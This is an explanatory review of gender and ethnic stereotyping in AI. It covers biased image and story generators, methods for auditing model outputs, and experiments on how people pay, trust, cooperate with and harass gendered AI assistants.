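Early image generators mostly produced pictures of men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites research from 2023 in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), participants, most of them women, looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of a person from a given country. The faces were mostly male, and many of the women did not see themselves in them.

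Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not reliably improve. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations from four generations of the model, and 76.4 per cent showed men. Even in historically female occupations, 57.6 per cent of the pictures showed men. These image generators therefore underrepresented women relative to the workforce, whereas the story models overrepresented them.

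Balestrio tested two newer commercial generators in January 2026, with 400 pictures for each of four prompts that mention no job, gender or ethnicity. This table shows the share of men:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, 70.6 per cent of the people in OpenAI's outputs were men, and 93.7 per cent of those in Google's were women. The OpenAI figure depends heavily on how the prompts were worded, since more prompts like "someone" would have produced a majority of women. Users have little chance of predicting this, because neither "someone" nor "a human being" implies a gender.

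Software classified about 96 per cent of the faces from both generators as white, and none of Google's 1,600 as Black or Asian. Balestrio treats these labels as rough proxies. Google's faces had darker and more varied skin tones than OpenAI's, a difference the racial labels don't show, although make-up and lighting may explain part of it.

Developers and users can add instructions for diversity to a prompt, but *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found that the effect varied widely between models. All these audits used still pictures, but video generators also have to give a character a face, and often a voice and a way of moving.

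### Prompts in languages with grammatical gender

A German speaker who wants a picture of a doctor of any gender may well type "der Arzt", which is grammatically masculine. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested how much such grammar affects pictures. They chose 200 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as the French "une sentinelle", a feminine word for a guard. They gave three image generators prompts with these nouns in French, German, Italian, Russian or Spanish, and with their English and Chinese translations.

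Masculine nouns produced men in 73 per cent of the pictures, compared with 22 per cent for the same ideas in English. Feminine nouns raised the share of women by only 3 points on average, and with DALL-E 3, feminine nouns in German reduced it by 28 points.

The translations may exaggerate the effect of masculine nouns. For example, the researchers translated the German "Wildfang" as "tomboy". A tomboy is a girl by definition, but a Wildfang can be any wild child, so more boys in the German pictures would be reasonable regardless of grammar. But the effect persisted when the researchers looked at occupations alone, and it was large enough that imperfect translations probably don't explain all of it.

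### How the characters reach people

Many people who encounter these characters did not write the prompt. Google's Gemini Storybook turns a request into a ten-page illustrated story, and Finkley and colleagues note that parents already read its stories to their children. A child may hear about a male bear even though no one asked for the bear to be male.

Image generators are also part of creative and office software, and Balestrio lists advertising and education among the fields they influence. The amount of bias that remains in published work depends on how carefully people select the model's output. An advertiser who needs one picture will probably look at several, but a textbook publisher who needs 200 arithmetic problems about people at work may check the arithmetic and not how many of the characters are women. If each problem comes from a separate request, much the same character could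 appear in most of them.

Synthetic survey respondents get even less scrutiny, because their answers are usually reported as percentages and nobody reads about the individuals. A company that built its sample with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Amidei and colleagues did would be reporting the opinions of a population with no Black people. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a review of 63 studies that used such personas, only 35 per cent of which reported anything about whether the personas were representative. It adds that correct proportions would not be enough, because a persona with a fixed identity behaves too uniformly, whereas a real person acts differently at work and at home.

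## How stereotyping in outputs is measured

One story about a female nurse shows nothing about a model's habits, so researchers run audits, which count across many outputs. An audit usually has five steps:

1. Write prompts that either leave a person's identity open or state it.
2. Run each prompt many times.
3. Detect the identity marker in each output, such as a pronoun, a name or a face.
4. Count how often each group appears, or how often particular words describe it.
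5. Compare the counts with a comparator (for composition) or with the counts for another group (for portrayal).

Error can enter at every step, and *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much. For its audit, AP-Bench, six recent models wrote 51,840 short texts about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners in 12 places.

### Errors in the counts

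The language of a prompt can change the result a lot. In a preliminary test of one model, 68 per cent of characters were women when the prompts were in English, but only 43 per cent when the same prompts were in Chinese. An audit in English therefore does not reliably show what Chinese speakers get.

Asking a model to state a character's gender can also change the gender it picks. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 79 per cent of its characters women when the prompt didn't mention gender, 48 per cent when the prompt told it to state the gender, and 67 per cent when the prompt asked for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation together. GPT-5.6's share of women rose from 88 per cent to 100 per cent when the prompt asked for gender alone.

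Small samples make estimates imprecise. If 24 of a model's 30 characters are women, its long-run share of women could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent. That is enough to show that the model leans towards women, but not to rank it against a model that produced 26 women out of 30.

Ethnicity is harder to detect in text than gender. In Chen and colleagues' stories about work, software inferred gender from names and was almost always right, but an American called Lee could be Chinese, Korean, Black or White. Zheng and colleagues used a language model to label each character's identity, allowing it to rely only on explicit statements in the text and not on names, jobs or cultural cues.

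This rule avoids bad guesses but leaves very little to count. The models hardly ever stated a character's race unless the prompt asked for it, so the audit could not measure racial composition in ordinary stories. The researchers had to tell the models to state a race, which may have changed the races they chose. The rule can also miss ethnic markers, because readers infer ethnicity from names such as Darnell.

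The researchers then excluded stated identities that did not match the official categories. This affected 29 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's characters in the five places where the researchers could compare race or ethnicity.

To check the labels, one of the researchers read 432 texts without seeing the labelling model's answers. On average, 90.5 per cent of the model's labels were right, and it found 94.5 per cent of those it should have found. These results are decent, but only one person did the check, so it is not known how often two people would have disagreed.

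A small error rate can matter when a group is rare. Suppose 98 of 100 nurses in a model's stories are women, and the software mislabels 5 per cent of each gender. It will count about five of the women as men, so the audit will report roughly 7 per cent men when the true figure is 2 per cent.

### Compared with what?

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, each of the six models invented a chief executive in the United States 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women. Whether that is far too many depends on what it is compared with. Women are 33.0 per cent of current American chief executives and 49.8 per cent of the population, and an equal split between women and men would make them 50.0 per cent.

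Auditors often measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares:

JSD = ½ Σ q log₂(q / m) + ½ Σ p log₂(p / m)

Here q is a group's share in the outputs, p is its share in the comparator, and m is the average of the two. Each sum runs over all the groups. The result is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no group in common.

Take a model that made 24 of its 30 chief executives women, so that q is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Against the current workforce, p is 0.33 and 0.67, and m is 0.565 and 0.435:

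- The first sum is 0.8 log₂(0.8 / 0.565) + 0.2 log₂(0.2 / 0.435) = 0.177.
- The second sum is 0.33 log₂(0.33 / 0.565) + 0.67 log₂(0.67 / 0.435) = 0.161.
- Half of each gives a divergence of about 0.17.

The same calculation gives the other scores in this table:

| Comparator | Women in comparator | Score for 24 women in 30 | Score for 6 women in 30 | Score for no women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current chief executives | 33.0% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
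| Population | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Equal shares | 50.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The divergence does not show whether women are over- or underrepresented. When compared with equal shares, a model that writes 24 women gets the same score as one that writes six. When compared with the workforce, it scores almost as badly as a model that writes none. An audit that reports the divergence should therefore give the shares as well.

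Equal shares and population shares are nearly the same for gender, but they differ widely for race. The American census figures in AP-Bench have eight categories, so equal shares would make 12.5 per cent of characters White and 12.5 per cent Pacific Islanders. Their shares of the population are 57.8 and 0.2 per cent. Equal shares also depend on how many categories are used. Splitting one of the eight groups in two would raise that group's combined share from 12.5 to 22.2 per cent.

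### Justifying a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that most audits simply adopt a comparator without explaining why outputs ought to match it. They call a comparator that does have this authority a target, and say that an evaluator has to make four commitments to justify one:

1. Say what the shares are shares of, and what the assessment is for. The paper assesses the main characters in repeated outputs, and assumes that the prompt asks for someone from present-day society rather than for a simulated workforce.
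2. Choose the population whose representation counts, and defend the choice. The paper chooses the residents of the place named in the prompt.
3. Decide how to divide the shares within that population. The paper gives every person equal weight, so each group gets its share of the population.
4. Pick data and categories to represent that population. For gender, the paper has to compare the characters with official figures on sex, which is not quite the same thing.

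Under its second commitment, the paper rejects workforce shares as a standard for stories. An invented chief executive isn't drawn from the real ones, so no single character can misrepresent who holds the job. The makeup of the real workforce results from education, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices and discrimination. Accurate statistics on that makeup don't show that stories should reproduce it. The paper accepts workforce shares where reproducing the workforce is the stated purpose, as in a simulation or a historical reconstruction.

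This argument depends heavily on the first commitment. If the prompt is read as a request for a member of American society at large, the makeup of the workforce will almost certainly seem irrelevant. But the prompt includes a job as well as a country, and many people who ask for an American chief executive probably want a typical one. Zheng and colleagues concede that the wording doesn't settle this and that their reading is a premise. Someone else could start from the premise that stories about work shouldn't mislead readers about who does it. If half of all fictional chief executives were women, readers might conclude that women no longer faced barriers to the job.

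The population target also gives strange results for some jobs because it is the same for every role. For example, it implies that half of the professional American football players in a model's stories should be women. The paper allows a target based on who is eligible for a job, but anyone using one would have to justify it.

Workforce shares need a justification, but population shares need one just as much, as Zheng and colleagues accept. For chief executives, the choice of comparator makes little difference to the direction of the result, because 77 per cent is above all three. The choice matters more for nurses, because a model whose stories had only women as nurses would be close to the workforce share and far from the population share.

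On AP-Bench, the models scored between 0.38 and 0.60 for race and ethnicity when compared with the population. Random variation explains little of this. The headline scores, which average race, religion and sexual orientation, were between 0.51 and 0.61, while simulated models that matched the population perfectly almost never scored above 0.033.

However, the instruction to state an identity may explain much of this. The scores for sexual orientation were between 0.78 and 0.93, in places where at least 94 per cent of people are straight. Scores that high require that few of the characters were straight. Models told to state an orientation may tend to pick an uncommon one, and something similar could have happened with race.

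### Comparing the words used for each group

When a prompt states a person's group, researchers study how the output portrays that person, since the prompt has already fixed the mix of groups. *Marked Personas* does this without a prepared list of stereotypes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 90 self-descriptions for each of 15 groups, in response to prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The method then finds the words that distinguish one group's descriptions from another's.

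The name comes from linguistics. A marked category is one that speakers mention explicitly, while an unmarked one is assumed. American texts, for example, more often mention that someone is Black than that someone is White. The researchers treated White people and men as the unmarked groups.

Simply comparing word counts would give too much importance to rare words, so the method uses weighted log-odds. For each word:

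d = ln((a + w) / (A + W − a − w)) − ln((b + w) / (B + W − b − w))

z = d / √(1 / (a + w) + 1 / (b + w))

Here a and b are the number of times the word occurs in the texts about the marked and unmarked groups, and A and B are the total numbers of words in those texts. The weights w and W come from a background collection of text and pull the results for rare words towards no difference. A word counts as distinctive of the marked group if z is above 1.96.

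In this invented example, each group's texts contain 10,000 words and W is 1,000:

| Word | Marked group (a) | Unmarked group (b) | Background weight (w) | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 500 | 510 | 50 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| strength | 40 | 5 | 2 | 1.79 | 4.4 |
| lantern | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.04 | 0.9 |

"Lantern" has the largest log-odds difference, but it occurs only twice, so its z-score is low. Only "strength" counts as distinctive. For a group such as Black women, a word has to pass this test separately against the descriptions of White people and those of men.

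The distinctive words for Black women included "strength", "resilience" and "beautiful", while those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". For White people they were mostly plain physical descriptions such as "blonde" and "freckles". None of the main distinctive words was negative. On an automated measure of tone that runs from −1 to +1, GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, so a test for insults alone would have found almost nothing.

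Positive words can still stereotype. "Resilience" is a compliment, but it implies that a person has had a lot to endure, and the models used it mainly for Black women and other women of colour. A reader who met only these characters could conclude that Black women's lives are defined by hardship. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was distinctive only of women. Pointing out that a woman is independent suggests that independence is unusual for women.

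The study also shows why a fixed list of stereotyped words can mislead. GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people contained more words from one list of stereotypes about Black people than its descriptions of Black people did. The list included "tall" and "athletic", which the model used for nearly everyone.

The method finds differences, and researchers still have to decide which of them are stereotypes. "Freckles" passes the statistical test for White people, but hardly anyone would object to it. The prompts also ask for a description of a group member, which practically invites a model to mention the group, so the results may exaggerate how often such words appear in ordinary stories. (The researchers did find similar patterns in stories, such as martial arts in those about Asian characters.)

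### Fixed-choice tests

A benchmark is a standard set of test items for comparing models. In a fixed-choice benchmark, the model picks between set answers, or researchers check which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability. BBQ, a widely used example, fills question templates with different groups to test whether the model's answers follow stereotypes. For example, researchers might tell the model that a man and a woman came to a job interview, then ask which of them was nervous. The sensible answer is that there isn't enough information.

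Such tests are easy to score, since nobody has to interpret a story, and they can cover many languages. EuroGEST, which compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine sentences, has about 71,000 sentences in 30 languages. Rowe and colleagues made most of these sentences by translating 3,565 English ones with Google Translate. In languages that mark gender, they had it translate each sentence twice, once as said by a man and once as said by a woman. They kept a gendered pair only if the two versions differed by at most two letters in one word.

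This worked fairly well. Professional translators agreed with the gender labels for 95.9 per cent of the sentences they checked. But the two-letter rule discarded many good sentences in Slavic languages, which often mark gender on several words. It also let in some bad ones, such as sentences about romance in which Google Translate changed the gender of the speaker's partner instead of the speaker's own, because it defaulted to heterosexual couples. And because the sentences were originally in English, the benchmark may miss stereotypes specific to countries such as Greece or Latvia.

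A model's overall EuroGEST score is its average masculine score on stereotypes of men divided by its average on stereotypes of women. If these are 0.66 and 0.60, the overall score is 1.1, and anything above 1 indicates stereotyping. Models generally scored higher in the languages their developers officially support, probably because a model has to know a language reasonably well to pick up its stereotypes. A score near 1 in Latvian, for example, can therefore mean either that the model is unbiased in Latvian or that it doesn't know the language well.

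### AI models as judges

Real conversations are too varied to score against a fixed list of answers and too numerous for people to read, so researchers increasingly have a language model judge them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest published example, OpenAI's test of how users' names affect ChatGPT, which can store a name and use it in later chats.

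One study took the first message of real chats and generated replies to it for users with different names. A second model then compared the two replies and decided whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype, for example if John was advised to become a doctor and Mary a nurse.

ChatGPT's replies vary even when the name stays the same, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the number of pairs that went against the stereotype from the number that fit it. If the judge found 40 pairs in 10,000 that fit the stereotype and 35 that went against it, the net rate would be 5 in 10,000, or 0.05 per cent.

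For gender, the net rate was below 0.1 per cent in all six models. The rate was higher when users asked for a story, exceeding 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The researchers tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, and found that the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. They found no significant differences in the quality of replies.

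The judge's decisions matched those of human raters closely for gender but less well for race, so the low rates for race are less trustworthy. Names are also only one way users reveal their gender, and Van Koevering and Field found that writing style affected replies when names did not. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the chats are private, though they can use the method on other models. OpenAI still included a first-person fairness evaluation in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6.

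A judge can also help to search for bias. The system in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) writes questions that differ only in the group they mention, has a judge score the answers, and then rewrites the questions that produced the most bias. It can also replace the explicit group with a first name or a stereotypical trait. This works well for finding a model's worst behaviour, but it can't measure how often ordinary users encounter that behaviour, because the system deliberately searches for questions that elicit biased answers.

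An AI judge may share the biases it is meant to detect. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tested this in two ways. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with a model from another company gave similar results, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.85. Replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones hardly changed the judgments, so the judge was not just reacting to the gender words. These results suggest that the judgments are consistent, but two models trained on much the same internet text could easily make the same mistakes, which only a comparison with human judgments can reveal.

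Van Koevering and Field asked GPT-4 to judge which of two documents had the more competent, senior, intelligent and powerful author. GPT-4 had also written some of the documents. The results measure GPT-4's judgments of the writing, which an employer might not share.

### What a good score leaves open

Each measure covers one kind of stereotyping, so a model can get a perfect score and still stereotype in another way:

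| Measure | What a model with a perfect score could still do |
|---|---|
| Composition | Make half of its chief executives women, and every one of them cold and childless |
| Word comparison | Describe women and men in the same words, but hardly ever write about women |
| Fixed-choice test | Decline to guess who was nervous, then write a story in which the woman is |
| Swapping users' names | Give Mary and John the same story about a female nurse and a male doctor |

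The last example shows an important limit of OpenAI's result. Its test detects differences between the responses that users get, so it cannot detect a stereotype that appears in everyone's responses. The low rates are good evidence that ChatGPT seldom stereotypes people because of their names, but they don't measure the mix of characters in its stories.

Some measures also reflect real products better than others. Rowe and colleagues point out that probabilities such as EuroGEST's do not predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular use. A chatbot does not choose between two ready-made sentences, and it may avoid the subject or follow its developer's instructions. Questionnaires given to personas have the same weakness. Audits of generated text are closer to real use, but they usually test the model without an application's instructions, memory or persona. In AP-Bench, Zheng and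 colleagues also turned off or minimized reasoning (the working-out a model can do before it answers) in most of the models, so a product that uses reasoning might produce different characters.

OpenAI's method is the most realistic of these because it uses real requests, although it replays only the first message of each chat. For most other applications, the developer would have to audit the finished product, using the product's persona and typical requests, and repeat the audit whenever the underlying model changes.

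Even a perfectly realistic audit would not measure harm to people, unless a demeaning depiction counts as a harm in itself. Zheng and colleagues say that establishing harm requires an account of exposure, mechanism and magnitude, and outputs alone provide none of these. For example, if a model writes the same stereotyped story twice, an audit counts both copies equally, even if a million children read one in a schoolbook and the user deletes the other unread. Eloundou and colleagues had access to millions of real chats, but they also say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

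## How people treat agents that seem male or female

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Nass, Moon and Green published one such experiment in 1997. Forty people took lessons from a computer with a recorded male or female voice. A second computer, also with a male or female voice, then praised the first one's teaching.

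In experiments with talking computers, participants thought the computer taught love and relationships better when it had a woman's voice, and technology better when it had a man's. They also took praise more seriously when it came in a man's voice. The voices were the only sign of gender, and the experimenters didn't pretend that a person was behind them. Nass and colleagues attributed such results to habit. In their account, a voice triggers the same quick judgments whether it comes from a person or a machine, and people don't stop to consider that a computer has no gender. Participants typically denied treating computers socially, so asking them in a survey would not have revealed the effect.

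Some of the group's other findings have not held up. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar repeated an experiment in which people had been polite to desktop computers, and found no such politeness. People may have got used to desktop computers. Conversational agents are newer and much more human-like, so the result doesn't settle whether people still apply gender stereotypes to them.

Studies of gender bias towards voice assistants have had mixed results. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) describes one in which people trusted a female voice more for a home system and a male voice more for an office system, which is broadly consistent with Nass's results. In another, researchers found no gender bias when people asked Siri for facts, sums or jokes.

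### Paying Johan and Johanna

*There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) describes a University of Limerick study in which 189 people did office tasks in virtual reality with the help of AI assistants. Participants received real money to divide between themselves and the assistants. They gave the female assistant, Johanna, 10.25 per cent less than the male one, Johan, for the same work.

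The assistants looked different but used identical technology, according to Mary Hausfeld, one of the researchers. The researchers tested two human-like avatars, Johan and Johanna, that sat next to the participant, as well as an ordinary chatbot and a desktop robot with no face. People trusted the human-like assistants more and paid them more, though they denied that a human appearance had influenced them.

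Participants also found Johanna less human-like than Johan. If people pay more to assistants that seem human, Johanna may have been paid less because the avatar was less convincing, regardless of its gender. Being female doesn't usually make an agent seem less human, and Mahmood and Huang's participants rated a female voice more human-like than a male one. An experiment with several male and several female avatars could show whether the pay gap came from gender or from how human the avatars seemed.

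An agent may lose more by seeming to be an AI than by seeming female. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human or AI competed for shares of money. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled human. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison with Limerick.

### Cooperation and exploitation

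Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 participants play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains the most by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers told participants whether each partner was a human or an AI, and whether the partner was female, male, non-binary or genderless.

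Participants also predicted what their partner would do, which gives some idea of their motives. Participants who defected while expecting their partner to cooperate were exploiting that partner. Those who expected their partner to defect too may just have been protecting themselves, so the researchers counted this as distrust.

In a 2024 preprint by Bazazi and colleagues, participants cooperated with female partners more than with any others. They cooperated with 55.0 per cent of female AI partners and 40.3 per cent of male ones, and with 62.2 per cent of female human partners and 39.1 per cent of male ones. The summary's emphasis on people exploiting female-labelled AI is therefore misleading on its own.

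The evidence of exploitation is that, when participants defected, they were exploiting the partner in 48.6 per cent of cases if it was female and 18.4 per cent if it was male. These are shares of defections, and participants defected against female partners less often. The following table converts the published percentages into shares of all decisions, with human and AI partners combined:

| Out of 100 decisions | Female partner | Male partner |
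|---|---|---|
| Expected cooperation and cooperated | 53 | 29 |
| Expected cooperation and defected (exploitation) | 20 | 11 |
| Expected defection and defected (distrust) | 21 | 49 |
| Expected defection and cooperated anyway | 6 | 11 |

Participants expected 73 of 100 female partners to cooperate, but only 40 of 100 male ones. Among the partners they expected to cooperate, they exploited about the same share of each group, just over a quarter (20 of 73 women and 11 of 40 men). They exploited more women because they expected more women to cooperate. That expectation is a gender stereotype, but it helped female partners more often than it hurt them.

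Labeling a partner as AI led to more exploitation. Participants exploited AI partners in about 21 of every 100 decisions, compared with about 15 for human partners. By the preprint's figures, the increase was somewhat larger among men (from about 16 to 24) than among women (from about 13 to 18). Men also cooperated less with AI than with humans, while women cooperated with both about equally often.

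It is less certain that an AI label reduces cooperation especially for female agents. People cooperated 7 points less with female partners labelled as AI than with those labelled as human, and there was no significant difference for the other three labels. The p-value was 0.038, and with four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 14 per cent of the time. Bazazi and colleagues also write in their summary that people distrusted male-labelled AI more than human men, but in their results, distrust was most common towards partners labelled as human men.

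### Whether the agent suits the task

In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) asked people to evaluate the credibility of assistants that appeared male or female and did a stereotypically masculine or feminine task. They defined credibility as competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

People did not prefer female assistants overall. Assistants that seemed very feminine got the highest credibility ratings when they did a feminine task and the lowest when they did a masculine one. The task made no difference for assistants that seemed masculine. If this holds more widely, companies can use a male voice for any task without making the assistant less credible, but a female voice will reduce its credibility on tasks that aren't traditionally feminine.

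One reason for caution is that the result depends on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was. Researchers can't randomly assign that perception, even when they randomly assign who gets a female assistant. People who see an assistant as very feminine may also be those who think most in terms of men's and women's jobs, in which case their outlook would explain part of the pattern.

### Persuasion by telephone

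A much larger experiment found hardly any effect of gender. Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University used an AI to phone about 4,300 American adults and try to change their minds about government spending. According to *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026), the participants first answered three questions on spending on national defence, which people tend to see as a masculine issue, and three on aid to the poor, which they tend to see as feminine. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to discuss each issue.

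According to the Russian newspaper Век (*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026), the researchers used 14 synthetic voices with different accents. Software transcribed what the participant said, GPT-4o wrote an answer, and one of the voices read it out. In a two- or three-minute call, the AI asked for the participant's opinion and then argued the opposite. Participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI, but the caller did not repeat this during the call.

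In this design, the same model wrote the arguments for every voice, so the researchers could change the apparent gender and little else. That has long been difficult with human speakers, because men and women who argue about politics often differ in how they present their arguments as well as in their voices. Even trained actors find it hard to keep their style constant in a live conversation.

On average, the calls shifted people's views towards the position the AI had argued for. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Participants' views shifted more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women's views shifted more than men's. Researchers can't randomly assign a participant's gender, so the difference between women and men may reflect something else about the people who took part.

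Accounts of the experiment differ on how large a penalty female voices faced for taking political positions at odds with gender stereotypes. A woman's voice arguing for more military spending would presumably be an example. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from Busby's own laboratory, reports "important penalties" for female voices but not male ones. Век calls the same effect small, and adds that it comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

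The smaller estimate is easier to reconcile with the main result. If female voices lost a lot of persuasiveness when they argued against the stereotype, they would have done worse overall, unless they gained about as much when they argued in line with it. Still, Videira and DeAndrea found the same pattern, in which a mismatch hurt female agents but did not affect male ones.

### Interruptions and mistakes

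Mahmood and Huang studied how people behave when an assistant makes a mistake. Their 40 participants (21 women and 19 men) ordered shopping through what they thought was a prototype smart speaker, but an experimenter behind a partition was choosing its replies. Each participant used six assistants, each with a neutral name, such as Cloud or Gamma, and a female, male or ambiguous voice. Each assistant was set up to get one item wrong by confusing words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower". It then either apologized or offered a $10 credit.

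Men interrupted the assistant during its mistake in 19.8 per cent of trials, and women in 9.6 per cent. The assistant's voice made no significant difference. Men were about as likely to talk over a male-voiced assistant as a female-voiced one, so a man talking over a female-voiced assistant is not necessarily showing sexism towards it. But the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect of the voice.

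Participants also rated the female voice slightly more competent than the male one (4.00 against 3.83 out of 5), the opposite of what Mahmood and Huang had predicted. The study used one voice of each gender, and the two came from different text-to-speech websites, so participants may just have preferred the better synthesizer.

Mahmood and Huang observed that men reacted more with their faces and bodies to an apologetic female voice than to an apologetic male one, averaging 1.47 reactions to the female voice and 0.61 to the male. These reactions included smiles and nods, but also shaken heads and hands thrown up in confusion. Men's ratings of satisfaction, warmth and competence showed no preference for the female voice, so they may not have liked it better. The paper is nonetheless best known for finding that men preferred female assistants that apologized to male ones that did, and *Gender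 Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) describes the result that way.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Participants in the Limerick study handed out money, those in Bazazi's had to guess a stranger's intentions, and those in Busby's listened to arguments about public spending. One stereotype could affect each of these differently. If people expect women to be cooperative, they will trust a female partner more in a game, but they might also pay a female assistant less because they assume it won't mind. That expectation has little bearing on whether an argument about the defence budget is good.

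People also rely more on gender when they know little else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants knew almost nothing about their partner except the gender label, while participants in the phone study heard a caller respond to their opinions for several minutes. Busby's result is less likely to be due to a weak gender marker, because most people recognize a male or female voice within seconds.

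If a female voice does better on some topics and worse on others, an experiment that combines the topics may find no difference. Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) argue in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* that companies should stop looking for one generally preferred voice, because the effect of features such as perceived gender and age depends on how well they fit the situation. They base this on five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls.

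Sample size matters too. When an experiment compares two equal groups, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

With 2,150 people hearing each gender of voice, Busby and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a very small real difference, about 0.09 standard deviations, at the usual significance level. If half of the 189 people in Limerick had worked only with Johan and half only with Johanna, that experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Experiments of this size tend to overestimate the effects they find, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance.

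The number of voices and faces in a study matters as much as the number of participants. Busby and colleagues used 14 voices, so one unusually pleasant or irritating voice would have had limited influence on the average. The study with only one Johan and one Johanna could not show whether the gap was due to gender or to some other difference between the two avatars, however many people took part.

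The phone experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI's apparent gender has little average effect on political persuasion, at least on these two issues in the United States. It can't rule out the Limerick result, because the two experiments measured such different outcomes. But someone should repeat the Limerick experiment with more avatars before anyone concludes that people generally pay female agents 10 per cent less.

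### How often people abuse agents

Estimates of how often people abuse chatbots vary widely. UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias* describes research by Verena Rieser's team at Heriot-Watt University. The team had entered the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon customers in the United States talk to chatbots built by universities, and found abuse in 5 per cent of interactions. Sexual harassment was the most common kind. UKRI adds that other research has put the share as high as 30 per cent.

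The law scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa gives higher figures for abuse in Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, including 10 to 44 per cent from a 2020 study and "up to 50%" from a 2025 one. The second figure is a maximum that may describe one unusual system or group of users, and other estimates are much lower. It is still the basis for the claim that half of all exchanges with machines are abusive.

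Researchers can also get very different percentages from the same behaviour. Suppose ten people each send a chatbot ten messages, and five of those people include an insult in one message. Half of the conversations contain abuse, but only 5 per cent of the messages do. A percentage therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers counted and which words they considered abusive.

Raw totals also don't show how common harassment is. Vijeyarasa reports that the female chatbot of the Brazilian bank Bradesco received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year, but a large bank's chatbot may receive many millions of messages in that time.

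According to Vijeyarasa, a 2023 experiment found that 18 per cent of interactions with a female agent focused on sex, compared with 10 per cent for a male agent and 2 per cent for a robot without a gender. The article gives neither the number of conversations nor the method of counting, so these figures are hard to assess.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that changing from a genderless robot to a male agent raises the rate of sexual talk by 8 percentage points, and changing from male to female raises it by another 8. Much of the sexual talk therefore seems to come from giving the agent any human gender, and a company that replaced a female agent with a male one would remove less than half of it. Talk about sex is also not necessarily harassment, especially if the user is just curious about what the agent will say.

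Automatic counts may also miss abuse. UKRI reports that insults to conversational agents differ a lot from those on social media and are more often sexual. Software trained on social media posts detects them poorly, so Rieser's team released new training data.

### How agents answer harassment

Early assistants often responded to harassment as if it were a joke or a compliment. According to West and colleagues, Siri answered a user who called it a bitch with "I'd blush if I could", and Alexa answered "You're hot" with "That's nice of you to say." These replies were scripted, so companies could change them quickly once the criticism became embarrassing. In 2017, Amazon added a mode in which Alexa answered sexual remarks with replies such as "I'm not going to respond to that." By April 2019, Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that."

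The newer replies are less flirtatious, but they don't tell the user that anything is wrong. Vijeyarasa complains that many developers still use stock lines such as "Hmm, I'm not sure what you meant by that question." A company might choose such a line because it is safe if the software has misheard an innocent question, and because it gives a user who wants a reaction little to enjoy, but it also responds to an insult as if it were a technical fault.

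Agents built on language models mostly compose their own replies, so post-training and the developer's instructions influence how they respond without fixing the exact words. There seems to be no recent published comparison of how the main agents respond to sexual harassment. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse. Its stated reason was the models' possible welfare, not how people see women.

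Finding a better reply to abuse is hard because people disagree about what is appropriate. In the Heriot-Watt team's studies, older users disliked replies that contained a joke, while younger users disliked evasive ones. UKRI reports that people generally gave lower ratings to responses from agents with female voices. The researchers suggest that people find it less acceptable for a woman to object to abuse.

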